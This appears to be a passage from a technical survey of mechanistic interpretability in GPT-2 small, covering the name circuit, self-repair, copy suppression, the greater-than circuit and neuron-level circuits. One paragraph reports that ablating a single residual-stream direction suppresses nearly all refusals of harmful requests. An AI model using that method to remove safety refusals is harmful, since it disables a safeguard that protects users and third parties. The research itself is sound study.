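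Backup heads are the reason why faithfulness is not enough. Imagine a model with two identical circuits, either of which can produce the answer alone. A researcher who finds only one of them gets a perfect faithfulness score and misses half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues therefore defined completeness. A circuit C is complete if, for every set K of its heads, removing K from the circuit and removing K from the full model M leave similar scores:

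$$\left| F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K) \right| \text{ is small for every } K \subseteq C$$

In the imaginary model, let K be the one circuit that the researcher found. Removing K leaves nothing of the circuit, but the full model can still do the task using the other copy. The large gap between the two results shows that the researcher missed that copy.

The 26 heads can form 67 million possible sets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried ten random sets and then each class of heads in turn, and found only small gaps between the circuit and the model. They then searched for bad cases by adding heads to K one at a time to widen the gap as much as possible, which produced gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The faithfulness score is also 87%, but this is a coincidence. The circuit and the model differ only in the heads and positions that the circuit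 leaves out, so something there must account for nearly the whole behaviour once K is removed, but nobody has worked out what. The sets found by this search are hard to interpret. For example, one consists of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head.

Researchers now call this kind of compensation self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it on ordinary text in several model families. They start from a head's direct effect, which is what the head's own output adds to the logit of the correct next token. If the direct effect is 0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2 when they replace the head's output with its output on unrelated text, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3.

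Self-repair was common in later layers, but incomplete and erratic. For the same head, it ranged from almost nothing to more than the head had contributed, in which case removing the head improved the prediction. Part of the repair comes from layer normalisation rather than from any backup. Without the head's output, the final vector is usually a little shorter, so layer normalisation divides by a smaller number and every other contribution grows. If the divisor shrinks by 2%, a logit that is 15 above the average rises by about 0.3. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for 30% of the repair. Another part comes from a few MLP neurons that normally erase some of what earlier parts wrote, and which neurons do this varies from prompt to prompt.

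Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does. The word "backup" suggests a part that stays idle until another fails. They propose that the later part pushes against the earlier one's signal all the time, and that removing the signal merely releases the push. To tell these apart, they changed the signal by degrees instead of deleting it, and measured how much a later part r contributed to the answer at each strength λ:

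$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

At λ = 1 the signal has its normal value, at −1 it has the value from a contrasting input, and at 0 it is halfway between. A part that switched on only when the signal was disrupted would give a flat line and then a rise, while a part that always counteracts the signal gives a straight line with a negative slope γ. In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true or false, 68 of 81 later units gave roughly straight lines, most of them with a negative slope. In the name circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach also gave roughly straight lines, all with negative slopes.

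That leaves three heads unexplained, and normalisation played a much smaller part here than Rushing and Nanda had found on other models and texts. But if Ahmad and colleagues are right about the seven, those heads hold "Mary" back on every run, even when nobody has removed anything, so a full account of the probability of "Mary" has to include them. There would then be at least two answers to how much of the lead over "John" in this one sentence is due to head 9.9, one from adding up outputs and one from removing the head.

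### One sentence at a time

All of the circuit's main scores are averages. When Miller and colleagues calculated faithfulness for each sentence separately, the scores for the middle half of the sentences were spread over as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. The outliers are probably less alarming than they sound, because calculating the score involves dividing by the model's own logit difference, and a small error can become a huge percentage when the model barely prefers either name. The spread among the middle half is the real problem, because an average can look good when overshoots on some sentences offset shortfalls on others. The scores were also consistently higher when the giver's name comes first in the opening clause, but the Mary sentence has the receiver's name first.

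The order of the names seems to change what happens inside the model. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) trace a separate circuit for each prompt from a single run. They start with the parts that directly raise the model's score for the answer. For each attention head in that group, they look for a small set of earlier contributions whose removal would stop the head from attending where it does. They then repeat the search for the heads that produced those contributions. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for a name sentence has on average about 85 parts, counting each position separately, and 154 connections.

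These circuits fall cleanly into two groups, one for each order of the names. Both groups use head 9.9, one of the name movers, but the signals it receives at the final token point in partly opposite directions. For "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at "to", and head 9.9 attends to the match. When the receiver comes first, as Mary does, that signal doesn't help, and head 9.9 relies on vaguer cues about parallel structure. These details are only suggestive, because a language model wrote the descriptions and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed a statistical test of whether their description fits. The method also can't trace signals back through MLP layers, so it can show that a layer wrote a signal but not why.

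Other work also finds that the order matters. The layer 5 features that Kissane and colleagues found respond to whether the repeated name came before or after "and". *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) compares feature-level circuits for "When Mary and John" and "When John and Mary", and reports that both agree closely with the known heads but differ in subtle ways. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) treats each sentence template separately, on the grounds that different templates activate distinct circuits.

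How much of a circuit carries over from one sentence to the next also depends on the size of its units. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, built circuits for 1,000 examples of each of six tasks, including the name task, in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. When the units were attention heads and whole MLP layers, typically 89% of the units in an example's circuit also appeared in at least half of the other examples' circuits. But these units were not particular to the task. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit.

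The result was reversed when the units were single neurons. Removing a task's own neurons hurt performance on that task far more than removing another task's neurons, but only about 4% of an example's circuit recurred in at least half of the examples. If GPT-2 small is similar, someone who filled in the missing MLP layers neuron by neuron for the Mary sentence would have to redo almost all of that work for the next sentence.

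### More than one circuit fits

Circuits with different connections may do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models for a simple copying task, varying only how common the copied tokens were. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but each worked about as well on the other's tokens. The connections that most circuits shared recovered at least 99% of the performance in all but the smallest model. Repeating the search on tokens of the same frequency also gave different circuits. The researchers conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable circuits, so finding one does not identify the mechanism.

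This weakens any argument from structure alone, including part of the argument from the two groups of name circuits, but it does not settle the issue. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which varies seven defensible choices in the analysis, reports that its circuits are not interchangeable in function. When Rai and colleagues tested circuits for variants of the name task on each other's sentences, they found no pair in which each circuit worked on the other's sentences. Apparently some differences between circuits are real and others are accidents of the search, and the only way to tell which is to test each circuit on the other's inputs.

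In very small networks, researchers can check every candidate. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes experiments in which several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour with zero error, and a single circuit had several possible interpretations. Nobody can run that check on all of GPT-2 small, but He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, ran a limited version for the name task. They used pairs of sentences with opposite answers and tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads. For each subset, they replaced the heads' outputs at the last token with their outputs from the other sentence, and counted how often the model switched to the other answer.

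Three heads were enough to switch the answer more than 90% of the time, but no pair among all 144 heads was. This is consistent with a circuit of 26 heads, because three heads can carry the answer at the last token while many others compute it beforehand. But the size of the circuit depends on the test. Three heads can switch the answer, 13 come within 0.1 of the model's score, and 26 make up the fullest account.

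The number of attention heads needed for the task also depends on the training run. Five models with GPT-2 small's architecture, trained from different random starting points, each needed only two. In ten training runs of Pythia-160m, a model of similar size, the number ranged from one to five, though all ten chose the right name at least 91% of the time. Accuracy on the task therefore does not reveal the mechanism, and an explanation of GPT-2's output may not hold for a retrained copy that gives the same output.

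Several steps in finding a circuit add to the uncertainty. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), the importance of each connection in GPT-2 small varies from one name sentence to another, even when researchers compute it exactly. A typical search averages these scores and applies a cut-off, so small fluctuations can produce different circuits. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative neuron circuits are common when a model is unsure of its answer and less common when it is confident. In the same study, setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their values with those from other inputs.

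*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) raises this worry most pointedly. The title refers to neuroscientists who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found statistically significant activity because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons. The paper collects cases in which interpretability methods, including causal ones, produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It recommends running every method on a randomised network as a control.

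The name circuit is unlikely to be a spurious finding like the dead salmon. Its duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads did the same jobs on random tokens, and unrelated search methods have found many of the same heads. The paper's second concern applies more directly. When a network has several pathways that can each produce the behaviour, an experiment can support one explanation without ruling out the others. The backup heads show that the name task has several such pathways.

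### When both names repeat

The rule of discarding the repeated name does not select a name when both names repeat. On the altered sentences that mention Mary a second time before John gives her something, the model gives the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time. The mean logit difference falls from 3.55 to 1.23, and the right name's average probability falls from 49% to 36%.

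The model still gets 77% of these sentences right, and the rule does not explain how. It also can't predict which sentences will fail, because it does not distinguish between them. Wang and colleagues noticed that the S-inhibition heads now attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which their analysis does not cover.

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the circuit itself on such sentences. The circuit did better than the model, although it should have failed.

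| Sentences | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| Receiver named twice before the gap | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| Receiver named three times before the gap | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

(They used their own sentences, which is probably why the model does better on the second kind than it did for Wang and colleagues.)

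When both "Mary" and "John" repeat, the isolated circuit gives the right answer every time because of how it is tested. To isolate the circuit, researchers ablate every path outside it. This leaves the circuit's repeat-detecting heads active only at the second "John", the one place where a name repeats in ordinary sentences. When "Mary" repeats too, the ablation removes the evidence of that repeat, so the isolated circuit detects only that "John" occurred twice. In the full model, head 8.6 divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John", but in the isolated circuit it attends mainly to "John". Ordinary sentences don't reveal this flaw because only one name repeats in them.

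Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits on the altered sentences. The new circuits used all the same heads as the original. They shared 92% of their connections with it when the receiver appears twice and 85% when she appears three times, and the added connections came from the extra words. So the heads that Wang and colleagues found matter well beyond the sentences they used, even though their three-step rule does not hold there.

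### What a narrow account can do

Wang and colleagues never claimed to explain whole outputs. They compare their work to biologists' use of model organisms, where studying one species closely reveals things that hold for others. Their surprising findings included negative heads, backup heads and induction heads that mark a position, and researchers have since studied the first two in other models and tasks. Neither the discoveries nor the later work required explaining why "the" gets 5% of the probability after "gave a bottle of milk to".

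Someone who asks why the model chose "Mary" usually means "why Mary and not John?" For that question, it is informative and well supported to answer that certain heads detect the repeated name and steer attention away from it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defends explanations of this kind on the practical grounds that an explanation is a simplified model for answering a stated set of questions, and its worth depends on how well it predicts and controls what the network does. By that standard, the name circuit is a good explanation of which of two names wins in 15 sentence templates, but a poor explanation of the probability of "Mary" in any one of them.

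Researchers can also prove narrow claims to a stated level of confidence. He and colleagues worked out how many interventions it takes to certify a claim such as "some set of at most three heads is enough to switch the answer", while keeping the chance of certifying it wrongly to 5% or less. In seven models of up to 7.6 billion parameters, they certified 220 of the 223 claims they tested about sets of heads, and in most cases they had correctly predicted how many interventions they would need.

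They did the same for a behaviour with more at stake, refusing harmful requests. In five models, 120 to 200 test runs each were enough to certify that removing one direction from the residual stream stops most refusals. With that direction removed, models that had refused between 65% and 91% of harmful requests refused at most 1.4%. A developer could rely on that result without being able to explain why a model refused a particular request in the words it used.

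## One attention head examined on all kinds of text

In the name task, head 10.7 attends to the correct name and lowers that name's score. Wang and colleagues guessed that this was a way of hedging. But they studied the head only on sentences that call for a name, and what it does there may be one case of a broader role.

In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied the same head on OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data. They concluded that the head has one main role throughout this text, and that its odd behaviour with names follows from that role.

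### Copy suppression in three steps

Their example is "All's fair in love and war". At the word "and", three things happen:

1. Earlier layers predict "love", a word that is already in the text.
2. Head 10.7 attends from "and" back to "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more of the probability for "war".

Without the head, the model continues with "love and love". McDougall and colleagues call this mechanism copy suppression. In another example, the text reads "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe", and the earlier layers predict "Adobe" again. The head makes "Adobe" less likely and the correct word, "passwords", more likely.

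To see how common this is, the researchers looked at the 5% of predictions where the head helps most, which account for half of its total benefit to the model. They counted a prediction as copy suppression if one of the model's ten most likely next tokens just before the head already appeared in the text, was among the two tokens the head attended to most, and was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. In a sample of these predictions, 80% qualified. This sample favours the hypothesis because it leaves out the cases where the head does harm or makes little difference.

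### Evidence from the weights

The head's weights are the same for every text, so they offer a check that doesn't depend on which examples someone picks. For each token s, let e_s be the output of the first MLP layer when the model reads that token in isolation. For each possible prediction t, let w_t be the column of W_U that gives t its logit. Two tables then describe the head:

$$O_{st} = e_s\, W_{OV}\, w_t, \qquad A_{ts} = w_t^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, e_s^{\top}$$

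The first gives the change in the logit of t when the head attends to s. The second gives the head's attention score for s when the residual stream predicts t. Both ignore layer normalisation. A head that suppresses copies should lower a token's logit when it attends to that token, and it should attend more to a token that the residual stream predicts.

Both hold for most of the vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, the token's own logit is among the ten logits, out of 50,257, that the head lowers most. For 95.7% of tokens, predicting the token makes the head attend to it more than to any other. GPT-2 uses the same table to read tokens and to predict them, so the second result might only mean that the head matches similar vectors. McDougall and colleagues tested this by replacing w_t with e_t, and the match became much weaker.

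The first result also holds on real text. In 78% of cases where the head put more than 10% of its attention on a token in OpenWebText, that token was among the ten it lowered most. Many of the exceptions in the vocabulary are function words such as "of", "the" and "their". This makes sense because an earlier "of" is not much reason to predict "of" next.

### How much of the head this explains

McDougall and colleagues then deleted everything the head does except copy suppression and measured how much of its effect survived. They applied two restrictions. The head could only copy from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicted as the next one, with averages in place of the rest. And from each of those tokens, it could only lower that token's own logit. They compared the resulting probabilities with the full model's, using the KL divergence, and did the same after replacing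 the head's whole direct contribution to the output with an average:

$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{only copy suppression}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{head removed}}}$$

The share was 76.9%. Restricting only where the head copies from gives 95.2%, and restricting only what it writes gives 81.1%, so most of the shortfall comes from what the head writes.

This is a more demanding target than the one for the name circuit, because the divergence covers all of the model's output probabilities and the text is not built around one task. But it is still an average and concerns the direct effect of one head out of 144. The test is also somewhat lenient, since the same restrictions preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, though none scored as high as head 10.7.

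The share also depends on the measure. The KL divergence gives little weight to unlikely tokens, and the actual next token is often one of them. McDougall and colleagues repeated the calculation with the loss, which is higher when the model gives the actual next token a lower probability. Copy suppression explains 82% of the head's average effect on the loss. But the head hurts almost as many predictions as it helps, and these effects cancel in an average. When the researchers counted the size of each change regardless of direction, the share fell to 45%. The 45% figure is more relevant to how the head changed the probability of the actual next word in a particular text.

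Part of the rest comes from the head lowering related forms of the word it attends to. After "prisons", it may lower "prison", and after "Wrap", it may lower "wrapping". In 42% of the cases where the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten it lowered most but was not the one it lowered most. In 90% of those cases, the one it lowered most was a related form of the same word. The strict test does not count the lowering of related forms.

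A second gap is how the head detects the words the model is predicting. The 95.2% result shows only that it attends to them. Part of the signal is w_t, the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit of t, but when McDougall and colleagues computed the head's attention from this direction alone, only 25% of its effect remained. Including related word forms and fitting a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary raised this to 61%. The head also uses something else in the residual stream, which they could not identify.

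In most of the worst remaining failures, the head attended mainly to a capitalised word. The researchers take this as a sign that their test misses some copy suppression, rather than that the head has a second function. In a companion post, *All's Fair in Love and Love*, McDougall, Conmy and Rushing name the head's unexplained input as the project's main limitation. They had long believed that w_t was the main input because they had only run experiments that made it look that way.

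The researchers also say they cannot explain precisely when copy suppression acts or how strongly. For a single sentence, their account therefore predicts which word the head is likely to suppress, but not by how much.

### What this changes in the name circuit

In the Mary sentence, the name movers in layer 9 raise the logit of "Mary", a word that is already in the text. This triggers copy suppression, so head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers that logit. The right answer in this task is always a name from earlier in the sentence, so the head always lowers the right answer's logit. The mechanism is not specific to names, and the label "negative name mover" reflects the researchers' choice of sentences more than the head itself.

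McDougall and colleagues tested the link by replacing what the two negative heads receive from the name movers with values from sentences with three unrelated names. Head 10.7 normally attends to the right name much more than to the wrong one. After the change, the gap in attention was only 0.08, and for head 11.10 it was almost zero. Head 10.7 behaves the same way on random tokens that repeat in the same order, which include no names. Of all the heads in GPT-2 small, it most strongly suppresses the token that would continue the repeat.

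Copy suppression also accounts for some of the self-repair in the name task. Removing the name movers weakens the prediction of "Mary", so the negative heads suppress it less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of this self-repair to the two negative heads. The backup name movers, in contrast, copy the name more when the name movers are removed, because they attend less to a name that the name movers are already predicting.

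None of this refutes the hedging idea, which was a guess about why the head exists rather than what it responds to. Removing head 10.7's direct effect turns the model from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. But this could be a side effect. McDougall and colleagues also suggest that models first learn to repeat words too readily and then develop heads to correct this.

*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports a sequence like this in three Pythia models. Early in training, the models copy the repeated name, which pushes their accuracy on the name task below chance. Heads that suppress that name develop later. Because the repeated name is the wrong answer, these heads help with the task, unlike head 10.7, and so may have a different origin. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) still gives the older reading, listing heads 10.7 and 11.10 as negative name movers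 that may hedge against overconfident errors.

### Most heads have several jobs

Head 10.7 appears to be unusual. Kissane and colleagues, who used sparse autoencoders to correct the account of the position signal, also used them to survey all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. For each layer, they trained one autoencoder on the combined output of the heads. Each feature is a vector with one segment per head, and the length of a segment indicates how much of the feature comes from that head. For each head, they looked at the texts that activated the ten features with the largest share from that head.

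In 14 heads, all ten features were closely related. Another eight had one or two exceptions, four had features of exactly two kinds, and the other 118 had a wider mix. Kissane and colleagues conclude that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things.

The researchers checked one case without the autoencoder. The features of head 10.2 suggested that it copies digits, such as the 8 in "Image 2/8" when "Image 5/8" comes later, and completes the codes in links to Twitter pictures. On test texts for each task, ablating head 10.2 changed the loss more than ablating any other head in its layer. Wang and colleagues had listed the same head as a backup name mover, so it has at least three roles.

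Other heads from the name circuit also appear in the survey:

| Head | Role in the name circuit | Main features on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | duplicate-token | repeated tokens (8 of 10 features) |
| 4.11 | previous-token | the previous token (all 10) |
| 6.9 | induction | continuing repeated phrases |
| 7.9 | S-inhibition | reasons and justifications, such as "because" and "in fact" |
| 9.9 | name mover | copying, usually of names |
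| 9.0 | backup name mover | specific ideas to do with time, focus or eyes |
| 10.10 | backup name mover | completions that start with a capital letter |

The three earliest heads in the table and name mover head 9.9 each do much the same thing on all kinds of text. But the features of head 7.9 don't indicate that it steers attention away from a repeated name. The autoencoder for layer 10 also contained features that suppress words from earlier in the text, and head 10.7 contributed most to them. This finding, from a different method, supports the account of copy suppression.

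The 90% figure depends on how broadly one defines a job. All ten features of head 5.10 track the topic of a text, but the topics are unrelated, so the survey counts the head as having several jobs. Tracking topics could equally be counted as one job. The survey may also miss some of a head's jobs, because ten features may not reveal the less prominent ones. It also leaves out anything that several heads do jointly.

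Studies of other models have found similar results. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) describes heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "1" into "2". On ordinary text, the strongest such head in Pythia-1.4B also completes acronyms, copies earlier words and favours larger numbers over smaller ones. Succession accounted for 38% of the head's reduction in loss, and 29% of the reduction fitted none of these four behaviours. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) reports that when models list several answers to a factual question, most heads promote some tokens and suppress others.

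McDougall and colleagues found signs of copy suppression in larger models, but no other head that did it as cleanly as head 10.7. The method that worked on this head tests a single rule, so to use it on most heads, researchers would first have to separate each head's jobs and work out when each job applies.

### Replacing heads with short programs

A faster approach is to have a language model write the explanations. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) gave a language model examples of where a head attends and asked it for a Python function that predicts the head's attention weights from the text alone. They produced 1,664 programs, one for each head in four models, for about $150. They scored each program by how much its predicted weights overlap with the real ones, where 100% is a perfect match. Using the best program for each head, the average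 score for GPT-2 small was 69% (an appendix gives 61%).

For 96% of GPT-2's heads, the best program was written for a different head. Many of the programs attend mainly to the first token of the text. The programs therefore seem to capture patterns that many heads share, and perhaps little of what distinguishes one head from another.

The researchers then ran the models with programs in place of the real attention weights, starting with the heads that the programs matched best. Replacing a quarter of the heads, which would be 36 in GPT-2 small, raised perplexity by as little as 16%. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the actual next token. This test used simple children's stories like those the researchers had used to write the programs. On six question-answering tests, programs could replace 30 to 40% of the models' heads without a significant drop in accuracy.

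The second result cannot show that the programs captured what those heads do, because in GPT-2, deleting the same heads did about as well on the question-answering tests until roughly half the heads were gone. Each test also had only 200 questions, so a score has a standard error of up to 3.5 percentage points and a small loss could go unnoticed.

Perplexity gives better evidence for the programs. In GPT-2, replacing heads with programs raised perplexity less than deleting the heads did, at every level the researchers tested. Programs from the wrong category raised it by more than 1,000% by the time they had replaced 5 to 10% of heads, so the match between program and head matters.

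Even a perfect program of this kind would explain only where a head attends, because the original W_OV matrix still determines what the head copies from there. A program whose only input is the text would also have trouble predicting where head 10.7 attends, because that depends on what the earlier layers are predicting. To predict that the head attends to "love", the program would have to work out that the model was about to repeat the word.

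## Opening the MLP layers, from one arithmetic task to whole models

The work on the name circuit left the MLP layers largely unexplained. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, picked a task in which these layers do most of the computation. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should continue with a number above 32, and it usually does.

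GPT-2's tokenizer splits an uncommon year such as 1732 into "17" and "32", but keeps a common year such as 1700 as a single token. The researchers left out the single-token years, because in ordinary text GPT-2 never receives "17" followed by a separate "00". They then generated 10,000 sentences, using 120 nouns for things that have a duration, such as "war", "dynasty" and "pilgrimage".

To score the model, they added up the probabilities of all the two-digit end years y that come after the start year s, and subtracted the probabilities of the rest:

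$$\text{probability difference} = \sum_{y > s} p_y - \sum_{y \le s} p_y$$

GPT-2 small averages 81.7%, where 100% would mean that it always puts all of its probability on later years. This score covers more than the logit difference between two names, because it includes every two-digit year. It also uses probabilities, so a model that predicted some other kind of word would get a low score. But it treats all later years alike, so a model that always answered 99 would score at least as well as GPT-2 small. GPT-2 small's probabilities drop off 15 to 20 years after the start year, perhaps because it has learned how long wars and dynasties tend to last.

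### From the start year to later years

To find the circuit, Hanna and colleagues used path patching with a second sentence that starts in 01, such as "The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17". A part of the model that receives this input makes years after 01 more likely, including those up to 32, which are wrong for the first sentence. When they patched each part's direct path to the output, MLP layers 8 to 11 and attention head 9.1 had the largest effects.

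Only attention heads move information between positions, so they have to bring the start year to the final "17". The researchers patched paths into the MLP layers and found that layer 9 relies on head 9.1, and layer 8 relies on heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11. (Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are also induction heads in the name circuit.) These heads attend from the final token to "32" and copy it, which raises the logit of "32" more than that of any other token.

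At that point the residual stream favours "32", a wrong answer. The MLP layers turn this into a preference for later years. The table gives the years that each layer affects, and how far the model's performance fell when the researchers patched that layer's direct path to the output or its paths through later MLP layers.

| MLP layer | Years it affects | Fall from direct path | Fall from paths through later layers |
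|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | mainly the start year itself | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | raises years after the start year | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | raises years after the start year | 56% | 16% |
| 11 | raises roughly the first 50 years after it | not given | none possible |

So layer 8 mostly prepares information for the other three, which do the comparison between them.

The researchers then tested the whole circuit by giving every part outside it the 1701 sentence. The probability difference was 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's score. When they gave only the circuit the 1701 sentence, the score fell to −36.6%, meaning the model put more probability on wrong years than on right ones. This is good evidence that the circuit does the comparison. But the test doesn't explain why the model expects a number at all, because the 1701 sentence also calls for a two-digit number. The name task had the same limitation,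 because its three-name sentences also call for a name.

### What single neurons contribute

Hanna and colleagues looked inside MLP layer 10, which has the largest direct effect. They patched each of its 3,072 neurons separately and found that most of them hardly matter for this task. No single neuron computes greater-than, because a neuron can only scale its fixed output vector. If we treat the final normalisation as fixed, neuron u changes the logit of end year y by

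$$c_u(s, y) = a_u(s) \times \left(w^{\text{out}}_u \cdot W_U[y]\right)$$

The activation a depends on the start year s, and the second factor depends only on the end year y. The neuron can therefore strengthen or weaken the same pattern of end years, but it cannot move the boundary between right and wrong years. That boundary has to change with the start year, because 40 is a right answer after 1732 and a wrong one after 1745.

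Several neurons together can approximate a greater-than comparison. Suppose one neuron is active for start years in the 30s and raises the scores of end years in the 40s and 50s, while another is active for start years in the 60s and raises the scores of end years in the 70s and 80s. Neither compares two numbers, but adding the outputs of enough such neurons gives nearly the same result as a comparison. The real neurons have less tidy patterns. When the researchers summed the outputs of the ten most important ones, they got a rough version of greater-than, and adding more neurons made it sharper.

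Hanna and colleagues could not establish what makes the neurons activate for the right start years. The vectors that enter the MLP layers lie along a curve in order of start year, which suggests that the neurons respond to position on the curve. But deleting the dimensions that contain the curve changed little. When they erased all the information about the start year that a linear method could extract from the heads' outputs, the score fell only from 81.7% to 64.7%. The layers may look up memorised answers for each start year. The researchers suspect that the layers do something between memorisation and real arithmetic.

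### When the circuit gives the wrong answer

The circuit works on some other prompts too. With everything else ablated, it kept 98.8% of the model's performance on sentences about something that started in one year and ended in another, and 88.9% on price ranges for luxury goods. On a rising list of years, it kept only 67.8%. Adding another MLP layer and two more heads to the circuit raised this to 90.3%.

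The circuit also causes errors by operating where it should not. After "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the right answer is an earlier year, but the model predicts a later one. It makes the same mistake with years BC, where the numbers should go down. Yet the model does not use the circuit for "1732 is smaller than 17", where it would help. Instead, it uses different heads and MLP layers and repeats "32".

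If GPT-2 small states that a war ended in 1732 and started in 1745, someone who knows the circuit can explain why the second year is later than the first. They cannot explain why it is 1745 rather than 1740, or what in the sentence activated the circuit, because nobody has traced what determines when the model uses it.

### Why researchers turned away from neurons

In the year task, the researchers knew what to look for. Working out what an arbitrary neuron does is much harder. The usual automatic method is to have a language model read passages that activate the neuron and write a description of it. A second model then tries to predict the neuron's activations on other text from the description alone, and more accurate predictions give the description a higher score.

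In 2023 this mostly failed. An OpenAI project tried it on a larger version of GPT-2 and found about 1.7% of the neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. That figure comes from *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, who started the project. Cammarata also recalls a study from the same year in which Anthropic had a person rate the neurons of a small one-layer model. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

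Superposition was one reason for these failures, and many researchers turned from neurons to features learned by separate networks, such as sparse autoencoders and transcoders. These networks only approximate the original model, so part of its computation is left in an error term that nobody can interpret.

### Small circuits made of neurons

In 2026 several groups argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier comparisons had put neurons at a disadvantage because they used an MLP layer's final output, which mixes all the layer's neurons together. When Arora and colleagues used each neuron's activation instead, the circuits were about 100 times smaller.

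They also changed how they estimate each neuron's importance. Their method, called RelP, freezes the nonlinear steps at the values they have on one input, such as the attention weights and the divisors in layer normalisation. The effects of the neurons on the output then become simple to calculate, and one backward pass through the network gives all of them:

$$\text{importance of } v = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big) \times \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

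Here v(x) is the neuron's activation on the original input, v(x′) is its activation on a contrasting input, and the last term measures how much the output measure m changes with v in the frozen model. The researchers use the frozen model only to choose the neurons, then test the resulting circuit in the real model.

Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a model with about 459,000 neurons. The model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", and the reverse after "The parent". Harder sentences put other nouns between the subject and the verb. About 200 neurons, fewer than one in 2,000, were enough for near-perfect scores on faithfulness (keeping only these neurons preserved the preference) and completeness (ablating only these neurons destroyed it). Circuits made of learned features were no smaller.

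This is a strong result about neurons, but the target is again a logit difference between two words. The ablation also set neurons to their average values and left the attention heads intact.

A second experiment came closer to explaining one output. For 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", Arora and colleagues traced what contributed to the combined logits of the model's top five next tokens. For the Dallas question, 257 neurons passed their cut-off. They hand-picked 23 whose automatic descriptions looked meaningful and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing the activations of the "state" group never changed the top answer.

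They also found that adjusting the strength of a single neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions. But the readable account of the Dallas answer uses 23 of 257 neurons, and the researchers acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### The claim that most neurons have one job

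Cammarata makes a much broader claim, that most neurons in modern language models are readable. The claim concerns neuron poles, because neurons in these models differ from those in GPT-2. In the gated design that many newer models use, a neuron's activation is a product of two numbers:

$$a_u = \text{SiLU}\left(x \cdot w^{\text{gate}}_u\right) \times \left(x \cdot w^{\text{up}}_u\right), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

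The first factor acts mostly as a gate. The second can be positive or negative, so the neuron can add its output vector or subtract it. Adding and subtracting are the neuron's two poles, and they may have different functions.

Based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Results were similar in much larger models.

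The essay also disputes the evidence for superposition, much of which came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network with a famous neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata attributes the unreadable neurons in its late layers to flaws in the architecture. With ordinary improvements and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories, such as all cars instead of one kind of car, but still did not combine unrelated things.

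On this view, most of the neurons that still seem to have several jobs started with one and expanded to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Other neurons only seemed to have several jobs because of a limitation in the tool. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated jobs, but many of those activations came just before the word "boat", which the tool missed because it only analyzed the preceding text.

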